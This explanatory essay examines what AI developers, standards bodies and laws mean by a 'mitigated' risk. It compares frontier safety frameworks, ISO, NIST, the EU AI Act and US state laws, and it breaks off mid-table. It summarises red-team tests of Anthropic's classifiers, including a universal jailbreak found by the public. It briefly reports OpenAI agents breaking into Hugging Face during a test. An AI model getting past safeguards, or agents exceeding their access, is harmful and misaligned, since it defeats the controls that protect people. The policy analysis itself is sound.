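# What AI developers, standards bodies and regulators mean by a mitigated risk

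## Risk, safety frameworks and the four meanings of "mitigated"

AI developers use the word "mitigation" for the measures they take against harm from their models, and also for the effect of those measures. A company may write that it has mitigated the risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the verb in October 2025 about serious mental health issues among ChatGPT users. The word can mean at least four things: harm has become less likely, harm is as likely as before but would be less severe, someone is watching for it, or someone else now has to bear it. The word alone does not show which is meant, although these situations are very different for the people at risk.

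### Risk before and after safeguards

A risk is the possibility of a harm, described by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be (its severity). Analysts measure severity in deaths, injuries, money or some other stated unit. When both likelihood and severity are expressed as numbers, their product is the expected loss. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000, although the actual loss would be either $1 million or nothing.

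A safeguard is a measure against a risk. For an AI model, safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs or outputs, restricting who gets access, and monitoring for misuse. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterward.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses these terms for successive steps. Google identifies the risks a model might pose, then assesses inherent risk by testing the model against its Critical Capability Levels. These are capability thresholds at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one, Google applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. Some mitigations are security measures, which keep outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained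 model). The rest are deployment measures, which include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and bug bounties.

Inherent risk in this procedure covers less than the definition suggests. The tests measure what a model can do. The frequency of attempted misuse comes in mainly later, as one of several factors that Google may weigh when it assesses the remaining risk. So a company can report that a model has reached a threshold, and that the resulting risk has been mitigated, without ever stating a probability.

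### From framework to report to announcement

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, that version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve described deployment mitigations, but only nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions under which they would halt a deployment. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

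Developers revise their frameworks often. Google's current version dates from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the European Union.

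A model report applies the framework to one model. It gives test results, names the thresholds the model has reached and describes the safeguards. OpenAI calls its reports system cards, while Google publishes safety reports and shorter model cards. A public announcement is what the company then tells a general audience in a blog post, a press release or a short social media post.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a claim passes down this chain. The rule at the top, which METR quotes, is that OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For the higher "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access,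 the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Its chapter on safeguards summarizes for the public an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that could be useful to attackers. Based on the internal report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

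OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), an announcement published the same day, repeats the opening of the system card almost word for word. It states that OpenAI "significantly strengthened" its protections and that Astra resists manipulation better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims are comparisons with an earlier product. The announcement omits the finding that matters under the framework, that the remaining risk is low enough. The system card presents this finding as a decision by the leadership, and the full grounds for it are in a document that the public cannot read.

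Qualifiers can also be lost when a framework is described elsewhere. Google's framework refers to plans to ensure that severe risks are "adequately mitigated" once a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind's public web page about the framework has the same sentence without "adequately". The word was probably cut only for brevity, but it was the only sign in the sentence that some risk would remain and that somebody had to judge how much.

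Sometimes a developer offers an assurance without publishing the evidence for it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking its promises to report on capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release, but at the time the public had no report to check this against.

### "Adequately mitigated" in the Seoul commitments

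The word "adequately" goes back to a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

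The signatories did not define the phrase. The closing notes explain only "frontier AI" and "home governments", and list what a threshold may consist of. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), uses "sufficiently mitigated" near the top and "adequately mitigated" further down, apparently as synonyms.

Readers can still infer a meaning from the rest of the text. The companies promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy it at all. On this reading, a risk counts as adequately mitigated when the residual risk is below the company's threshold.

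The threshold is not firm enough to define "mitigated", because each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and judges for itself whether it has stayed below. AGORA's copy also shows that a threshold can be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which the company deploys the model. Suppose a company states its threshold as an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. Even if a filter on the model's answers keeps most people from using that ability, the model still has it, so the filter has not clearly brought anything back below the threshold. A threshold stated as a yearly probability of mass deaths would avoid this difficulty, but it would require a number that hardly anyone can supply. The signatories added that it should be possible to assess whether a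 company has breached a threshold, but they did not say who would assess it.

Companies have since tried to be more specific. Google deems its deployment mitigations adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm from a release "to an acceptable level". Tying the standard to probability is progress, but it now depends on the meaning of "acceptable" as it previously depended on "adequate". OpenAI uses the verb "minimize", and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) it promised stronger requirements for what it means to minimize a risk sufficiently. Standards bodies and legislators have their own definitions.

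*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Because companies already use these practices, immature science cannot fully explain the low scores.

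### One invented example with four outcomes

In this invented example, a company's model attracts 200 attempts at misuse a year. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage, which the company has to pay for. The company can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 successes a year and so a loss of 2 × $50 million = $100 million, which is the inherent risk. It then takes one of the four measures in the table.

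| Measure | Expected successes a year | Loss per success | Expected total loss | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | $50 million | $100 million | The company |
| (a) A filter cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.25% | 0.5 | $50 million | $25 million | The company |
| (b) Containment limits the damage from each success | 2 | $12.5 million | $25 million | The company |
| (c) A monitor records 90% of successes, and nobody acts on the records | 2 | $50 million | $100 million | The company |
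| (d) A contract moves the whole loss to customers | 2 | $50 million | $100 million | The customers |

A press officer could say "we have mitigated the risk of misuse" about any of the four measures, and could defend the word "mitigated" in each case.

The filter and the containment save the same amount on average, but losses are spread differently across years. If attempts succeed or fail independently, about 61% of years with the filter have no successful misuse, and the remaining years have losses of $50 million or more. With containment, only about 13% of years are free of incidents, but the typical loss is much smaller. People who fear a single ruinous event will prefer containment, while those who want misuse to be rare will prefer the filter.

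The monitor has the most impressive figure in the table because it catches nine in ten successful attacks. It does not change the expected loss, though, because recording an attack afterward does not undo the damage. If staff used the records to block an attacker before the next attempt, or to stop an attack halfway, the loss would fall. The company could then report the saving as the result of fewer successful attacks or less damaging ones.

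The contract looks best in the company's own accounts, where it cuts the expected loss from $100 million to zero. Customers are worse off, and everyone else is as exposed as before. Whether the company has "mitigated" anything depends on whose risk is meant, and writers can refer to "the risk" without specifying whose it is.

Even the filter's benefit depends on the 200 attackers not switching to another company's model. Google acknowledges a similar limit for some of its own mitigations, which it expects to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

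The example is invented and unrealistically neat. Real developers rarely know how many people will try to misuse a model, what share of them will succeed or how much harm each success will do. Google writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that it relies on expert estimates for some of the quantities. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. Experience after release is limited evidence while the numbers are small. In the example, a year without a single success would happen roughly one year in seven even with no filter, so one such year after installing the filter would be only weak evidence that it works.

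## How standards bodies and laws define mitigation

Most official texts on AI risk use the word "mitigation" without defining it. They do define related terms, such as risk, residual risk and risk treatment, and what a company may count as mitigation depends largely on those definitions. For example, a developer that buys insurance against claims over its model has treated the risk under the general ISO standard on risk management. Under the framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it has transferred the risk, which is different from mitigating it. Under the international guide for product safety standards, it has not reduced the risk.

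### Insurance in ISO 31000 and in the NIST framework

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's set of guidelines for managing risk in any kind of organisation. Its vocabulary, published separately as ISO 31073, defines a risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and risk treatment as the process of modifying a risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition of ISO 31073.

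ISO (2018) lists seven ways to treat a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, or take on more of it to pursue an opportunity. It can remove the source, change the likelihood or change the consequences. It can share the risk with others, for example through contracts or "buying insurance", or keep it by informed decision. A company that studies a risk, decides to accept it and changes nothing has therefore treated it in ISO's sense. The list is wider than the definition here, because keeping a risk does not modify it.

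ISO's vocabulary mentions mitigation only in a note, which says that treatments that deal with negative consequences are "sometimes referred to as" risk mitigation, elimination, prevention or reduction. The note describes this usage without prescribing it. It lists mitigation and elimination as though they were loose synonyms, although mitigation, unlike elimination, usually leaves some risk. Insurance deals with a negative consequence, financial loss, so a company can cite the note to support calling its insurance policy a mitigation.

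NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. Insurance and contracts that shift liability transfer a risk rather than mitigate it. NIST does not say what mitigating covers, but a nearby item on resources refers to reducing "the magnitude or likelihood of potential impacts", which is probably the best guide to the intended meaning.

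NIST's framework gives two conflicting definitions of residual risk. The chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) borrows ISO's definition, the risk that remains after treatment. The Core, another chapter, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

The invented company with an expected loss of $100 million a year from misuse shows how much these can differ. After it installs the filter, $25 million of expected loss remains, which is the residual risk on ISO's definition. A manager who ticks off misuse as "mitigated" has no unmitigated risk to add up, and could enter zero. If the company instead moves the whole loss to its customers by contract, it has treated the risk and has no remaining loss of its own. But nobody has mitigated anything in NIST's sense, so the full $100 million belongs in the sum. NIST also wants organisations to document this sum as it affects a system's buyers and end users,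 who would pay in this case.

The second result is more useful to the public, and it depends on distinguishing risk transfer from mitigation. NIST is revising the framework and could reconcile the definitions in the process.

### Whose risk the standards count

ISO and NIST differ over insurance partly because they consider risks to different people. ISO 31073 defines terms for "risks faced by organizations", and an organisation with good insurance is better placed to meet its financial objectives after an accident. The insurance may also help compensate the victims, but it does not make people less likely to be hurt.

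Product safety standards define risk in terms of harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for committees that write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. A risk reduction measure has to eliminate a hazard or reduce a risk, so insurance does not count. ISO and IEC confirmed the guide as current in July 2025.

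ISO 31000 advises organisations to weigh all their obligations, their voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders when they choose a risk treatment, and to make stakeholders aware of the risk that remains. The voluntary commitments would include the Seoul commitments for a company that signed them. ISO also defines risk sharing as an "agreed distribution" of risk with other parties. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to carry that risk, so a developer that leaves them to bear the harm has not shared the risk in ISO's sense.

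Standards bodies also differ on who sets the limit. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its own risk criteria, in keeping with its values, objectives and resources. ISO/IEC describe tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as the same thing. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, but expects organisations to follow existing rules for their sector and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no rules exist. For the most capable AI models, this comes close to letting the developer set the limit, and developers have written their own acceptance criteria.

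ISO/IEC Guide 51 also advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no information, because readers are likely to take them as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor covering" instead of "safe floor covering". The advice is worth applying to "mitigated", which has the same weakness. The word adds little when a company reports how many harmful requests its filter stopped in a test, and under what conditions.

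### Safe design before guards, and guards before warnings

Guide 51 ranks protective measures, whereas ISO 31000 does not rank its seven treatments. Committees that use Guide 51 must follow its ranking. First comes inherently safe design, which means changing the product itself to remove a hazard or reduce a risk. Guards and protective devices come second, for cases where design cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough, and information for users comes last.

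ISO/IEC use this order because protection built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail or "be violated", and users may not follow instructions. Information for users must therefore never replace built-in protection or guards.

Medical device manufacturers use the same ranking under ISO 14971. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives the example of a single-use device that can infect patients if it is reused. The manufacturer may design the device so that nobody can use it twice, or print a warning against reuse on the packet. Both address the same hazard, but the design change ranks higher.

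A protective measure under ISO 14971 can lower the probability of harm, its severity or both, so the term covers both the filter and the containment in the invented example. According to BSI, the manufacturer must check separately that the measure is in place and that it works. The manufacturer estimates the residual risk again and compares it with criteria for acceptability. If the risk is still too high and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may try to show that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If that fails, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon development. The manufacturer must also check that the new measures have not created new risks.

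An AI company that reports having "deployed a classifier" has shown only that the measure exists, which is equivalent to passing the first check.

The ranking applies roughly to AI models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes filtering hazardous chemical and biological data out of a model's training material, so that the model is less likely to gain the dangerous ability. This is close to inherently safe design. Identity checks on users and filters on a finished model's inputs and outputs are guards. A usage policy that forbids weapons work is information for users. Refusal training is harder to classify. It changes the product, as design measures do, but the ability usually stays in the model, and a cleverly written prompt (a "jailbreak") may bring it out. It probably belongs with the guards, because it can be violated,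 as ISO/IEC warned that guards can be.

The guide also fits attackers poorly. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this means misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and its examples of users are elderly people, children and people with disabilities. An attacker may spend a week looking for a way around a safeguard and then publish it, which these users would not usually do.

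None of these texts settles whether monitoring counts as mitigation. It is absent from ISO's list of treatments, and ISO 31000 describes it as a way to ensure that treatments work and continue to work. But the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the vocabulary defines a "risk control" as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, which is broad enough to include a monitoring system, and a note adds that controls do not always have the intended effect. ISO/IEC include supervision among their examples of risk reduction measures. BSI count alarms as protective measures when they alert people in time to prevent harm. The NIST framework lists "detective" controls beside impact mitigation as options. Taken together, the product safety texts suggest that a monitor would count if it leads somebody to intervene, which would exclude a log that nobody reads.

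### What company frameworks leave unstated

AI companies wrote their safety frameworks largely outside this tradition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares example frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, Guide 51, ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO's general approach to AI. The memo came out of a meeting at Oxford, and its 23 authors include people from universities, standards organisations and AI policy groups.

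What the companies call mitigations or safeguards corresponds to risk treatment in the standards. ISO sorts treatments by their effect, such as removing the source of a risk, changing its likelihood or changing its consequences. The companies' frameworks mostly sort mitigations by where they belong in the company's operations, into safety and security measures or deployment and security measures. These categories don't show whether a measure is meant to make harm less likely or less severe. This partly explains why the same word can cover four such different situations.

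Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often left three more basic matters implicit, one of which was the definition of risk itself. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and Microsoft appears to rely on the same idea. When the definition is unstated, claims about mitigation are unclear too. If the baseline includes many rival models with the same ability, a company may need very few safeguards before it can report that its own contribution is small.

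The frameworks also gave few reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic, among the most explicit, said it had modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological material. It was unclear whether thresholds for different dangers represented equal risk, such as whether reaching a given level in biology was as serious as reaching the same level in AI research. Aviation has a firmer criterion of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

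Under the standards, an analyst would have to turn a model's test scores into an estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm. The frameworks rarely explain how to do this, or how to combine the results of several tests. Without that estimate, nobody can subtract the effect of a safeguard to find the residual risk.

The companies listed measures they might use to treat risks but seldom explained how they planned to carry them out. According to the memo, OpenAI is a rare exception because its framework contains a plan for selecting safeguards and establishing that they are sufficient. The memo gives Meta and Microsoft as examples of companies that referred to residual risk. Google's current framework also covers residual risk, so part of the finding is out of date.

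The comparison covers only published documents, and companies may do some of the missing work internally. The standards also have limitations. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow for this field, and its risk standards are abstract and were conceived before general-purpose AI models. The company frameworks include useful measures that the standards mostly lack, such as staged release and early warning tests that trigger a deeper assessment.

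Even this careful memo uses the word slightly inconsistently. It uses "mitigations" for the whole range of company measures, but its summary of ISO's list mentions eliminating the source of a risk, reducing its likelihood "or mitigating its potential consequences". In that sentence, "mitigating" means only making the harm smaller.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Legislators have borrowed from both traditions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, but its list of definitions has no entry for mitigation.

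Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The order of measures is similar to that in product safety. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then apply mitigation and control measures to risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) the required information and, where appropriate, training.

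In this clause, mitigation therefore has a narrow meaning: it comes after design and deals with the risks that design could not remove. The meaning is wider elsewhere in the same article, where mitigation includes design work. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Neither meaning includes insurance, because insurance does not change the system or give its users information.

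Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, risk management measures must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, until it is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice it is usually the provider, because the Act lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the high-risk uses it lists. National market surveillance authorities can challenge the result later, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

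These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 9 does not yet bind providers of these systems in December 2026.

Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at EU level, meaning large-scale risks that come with the models' high capabilities. They must also test the models adversarially, report serious incidents and keep adequate cybersecurity. The article does not rank measures or mention acceptable residual risk. To find out what "mitigate" means, providers have to turn to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they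 can use to show compliance.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter restores much of what Article 55 leaves out. Signatories define tiers of systemic risk, decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it is. Providers make this judgement themselves, but they have to send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. The chapter explains safety mitigations largely through examples, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse, releasing it in stages, monitoring and filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving other people tools to mitigate the risk themselves.

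METR based its example framework mainly on this chapter, and the framework shows how broad the category of mitigation can be in practice. For a model that could help with cyberattacks, the required mitigations include checking users' identities before giving them the advanced abilities, and monitoring to detect criminals, ban them and possibly alert the police. These should make successful attacks less likely. For a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, one mitigation is to tell governments, safety organisations and the public about the ability. The only mitigation listed specifically for external release is to monitor how outside users employ the model for AI development. METR, an experienced evaluation group, lists this monitoring as a required mitigation without further explanation, and does not attach a ban or any other response to what it finds. METR cautions that the Code does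 not prescribe these particular measures and that they may be insufficient.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to comply. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require mitigation measures. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

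Two of these powers apply directly to what companies claim. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. If a provider offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can also make that offer binding, in which case the provider would benefit from having written down exactly what the measures are supposed to achieve.

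### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates disclosure more than model safety. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it applies mitigations based on its capability assessments, how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment or extensive internal use, and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The law does not define "mitigation" or set a maximum level of residual risk, and it leaves developers to judge whether their mitigations are adequate.

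The developer must follow its framework once the framework is published. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, so the law gives a cautious legal department some reason to prefer words like "appropriate". Anything Ziosi and colleagues found missing from the frameworks can also stay missing when the frameworks become legally binding.

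SB 53 goes further than the European rules by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond reports to regulators, so a misleading statement in a blog post or interview could violate it.

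There is an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception could matter in a case about the word "mitigated". A developer whose only safeguard was a monitor might argue that others in the industry call monitoring a mitigation, and could cite METR's example as support. The attorney general could answer that an ordinary reader takes the word to mean that the danger has shrunk.

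The ban is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Altman's statement about the mental health of ChatGPT users would fall outside this definition, because such harm affects people one at a time. If any law covers such claims, it is general consumer protection law.

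New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's SB 53. The legislature's original version would have limited the risk itself by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. The amended act drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Like SB 53, it does not define "mitigation" and lets the developer judge first whether its safeguards are adequate. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

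Federal law could replace both the California and New York laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main ideas of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into a national statute and bar states from keeping their own rules. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the proposal's duties on testing, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI had left undefined. A federal body would test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The Institute's main concern is that Congress could abolish state law quickly, while the test methods and qualified assessors that the new system needs would take years to develop. Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days later, under which the government could stop or reverse the deployment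 of a model that failed its tests. A public authority would then make the final decision on whether a mitigation was adequate, which neither California nor New York provides for.

### Which of the four meanings each text admits

In the table, "open" means that the text does not clearly include or exclude the meaning. The entries for ISO 31000 show what counts as risk treatment, because ISO mentions mitigation only as a name people sometimes use for risk treatment. The entries for Guide 51 and ISO 14971 show what counts as risk reduction or risk control.

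| Text | Harm less likely | Harm less severe | Someone is watching | Someone else bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073 | Yes | Yes | Not as treatment, possibly as a control | Yes, by agreement |
| Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | Yes | Yes | Only if it helps to prevent or limit harm | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | Open | No, transferring is a separate response |
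| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes | Yes | Open, as a control measure | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, among the Code's examples | Open, since the Code counts tools that help others protect themselves |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Open | Open, but hard to fit with a risk measured in deaths, injuries and damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Open | Open, as in California |

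## Mitigation as a lower probability or a smaller harm

All the standards and laws compared above accept making a harm less likely or making it less severe as mitigation. AI companies also accept both, but their safety frameworks deal mostly with likelihood.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of companies that develop the most capable models. Its report on members' practices, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), defines mitigations as protective measures "with the goal of reducing the risk" of severe harms. Because the definition depends on the goal, a filter meant to reduce that risk would count as a mitigation even if it stopped nobody. The Forum treats effectiveness as a separate matter that developers have to test.

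The Forum describes five types of mitigation. Developers can limit what a model knows, train it to refuse, detect and interrupt misuse, control access, or help others defend themselves, for example by supporting the screening of DNA orders. Limiting knowledge and training refusals make an attacker less likely to get help. Interrupting misuse can prevent a harm or only reduce it, depending on how early the developer steps in.

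### Three standards for a lower probability

Google considers its safeguards adequate if they have brought the increase in the likelihood of harm from a release down to an acceptable level. It uses two baselines to measure that increase. It defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. When it assesses a release, it may also consider what other public models can do and how good their safeguards are.

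Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that neither using the product nor stealing the model's weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The attackers it specifies differ by threshold. They are individuals and relatively small teams for known chemical and biological weapons, and include teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs for new weapons. Once a model can automate AI research, they include top-tier states, and Anthropic also wants controls that would bind even a company's chief executive.

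This is more specific than Google's test, but "significantly" is open to interpretation. If a million people each became one in ten million more likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year, no individual would be significantly more dangerous, but together they would add one expected catastrophe every ten years. Anthropic probably means to cover this combined risk, though its wording is ambiguous.

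The standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry. For its own models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections and expects to keep meeting the standard for known weapons. It does not guarantee this, because attackers continually adapt.

OpenAI has no single test of likelihood. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 offers three claims that can support a finding that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk from malicious users:

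- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** the model may help, but monitors stop or catch the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not use the model in a way that poses a risk of severe harm.

At least one of these claims has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm, but the claims concern different quantities. Robustness lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and trust-based access lowers the number of attackers among the users. Usage monitoring can cut the number of attempts, and can also reduce the harm by stopping an attack already under way.

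OpenAI lists possible evidence for each claim. For robustness, the evidence includes how often expert testers succeed with a given amount of resources. For monitoring, it includes detection rates, response times and the time needed to patch a new jailbreak. For trust-based access, the only assessment listed is a gradual release to more users, with careful monitoring for abuse. The evidence that users deserve trust would come from monitoring them, so an abuser whom the monitoring missed would look trustworthy.

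According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

The framework requires OpenAI to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but does not give the thresholds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, writing as ailabwatch, thought the new version was clearly better than the old one. He objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework was not much of a commitment. The objection applies to Google and Anthropic too, because none of the three companies states a probability above which it would consider its safeguards inadequate.

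### Why OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the method of measuring a safeguard by testing a model for dangerous abilities with and without it and comparing the scores. In its framework's change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and promises a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. It barely explains why the method is flawed, but the rest of the framework suggests some reasons.

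OpenAI runs capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Suppose this version answers 80% of the questions in a biology test correctly, and the version with refusal training answers only 5% correctly because it refuses the rest. The 5% score reflects how the model responds to someone who asks plainly. An attacker with a working jailbreak may get the 80% performance, because the knowledge is still in the model.

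The method can also underrate safeguards. If a company bans users after their second suspicious request, or gives access only to verified laboratories, the model is unchanged and may score 80% again, even though far fewer attackers could use it. OpenAI makes the same general point in its change log, that reducing risk usually does not require reducing capability.

Testers can instead attack the safeguard directly and record how often they get past it. This is better evidence, but the rate is still a poor estimate of the probability of harm.

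### One published test of a safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It published an evaluation titled *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

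Anthropic then tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

Finally, Anthropic put a version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one did so with a universal jailbreak.

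The same kind of safeguard therefore had a perfect record against paid experts, blocked about 95% of an automated set of attacks, and failed within a week against the public. These results are compatible because the tests used different versions of the classifiers, different attackers and different definitions of success. In its report four months later, the Frontier Model Forum said the classifiers had successfully defended against universal jailbreaks over thousands of hours of attacks, which fits the results for the prototype but not those for the public demonstration.

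The evaluation is still relevant because Anthropic promised in its July 2026 policy to keep filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers.

### From a block rate to a probability of harm

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and 40 people a year seriously try to use the model for a biological attack. Each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding without the model and a 1% chance with its full help. The figures for the attackers are invented because nobody has reliable ones. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one attack that the model made possible, under different assumptions.

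| Assumption | Attackers who get help | Yearly chance of an added attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 27% |
| Filter, and each attacker tries once | 5% | 1.6% |
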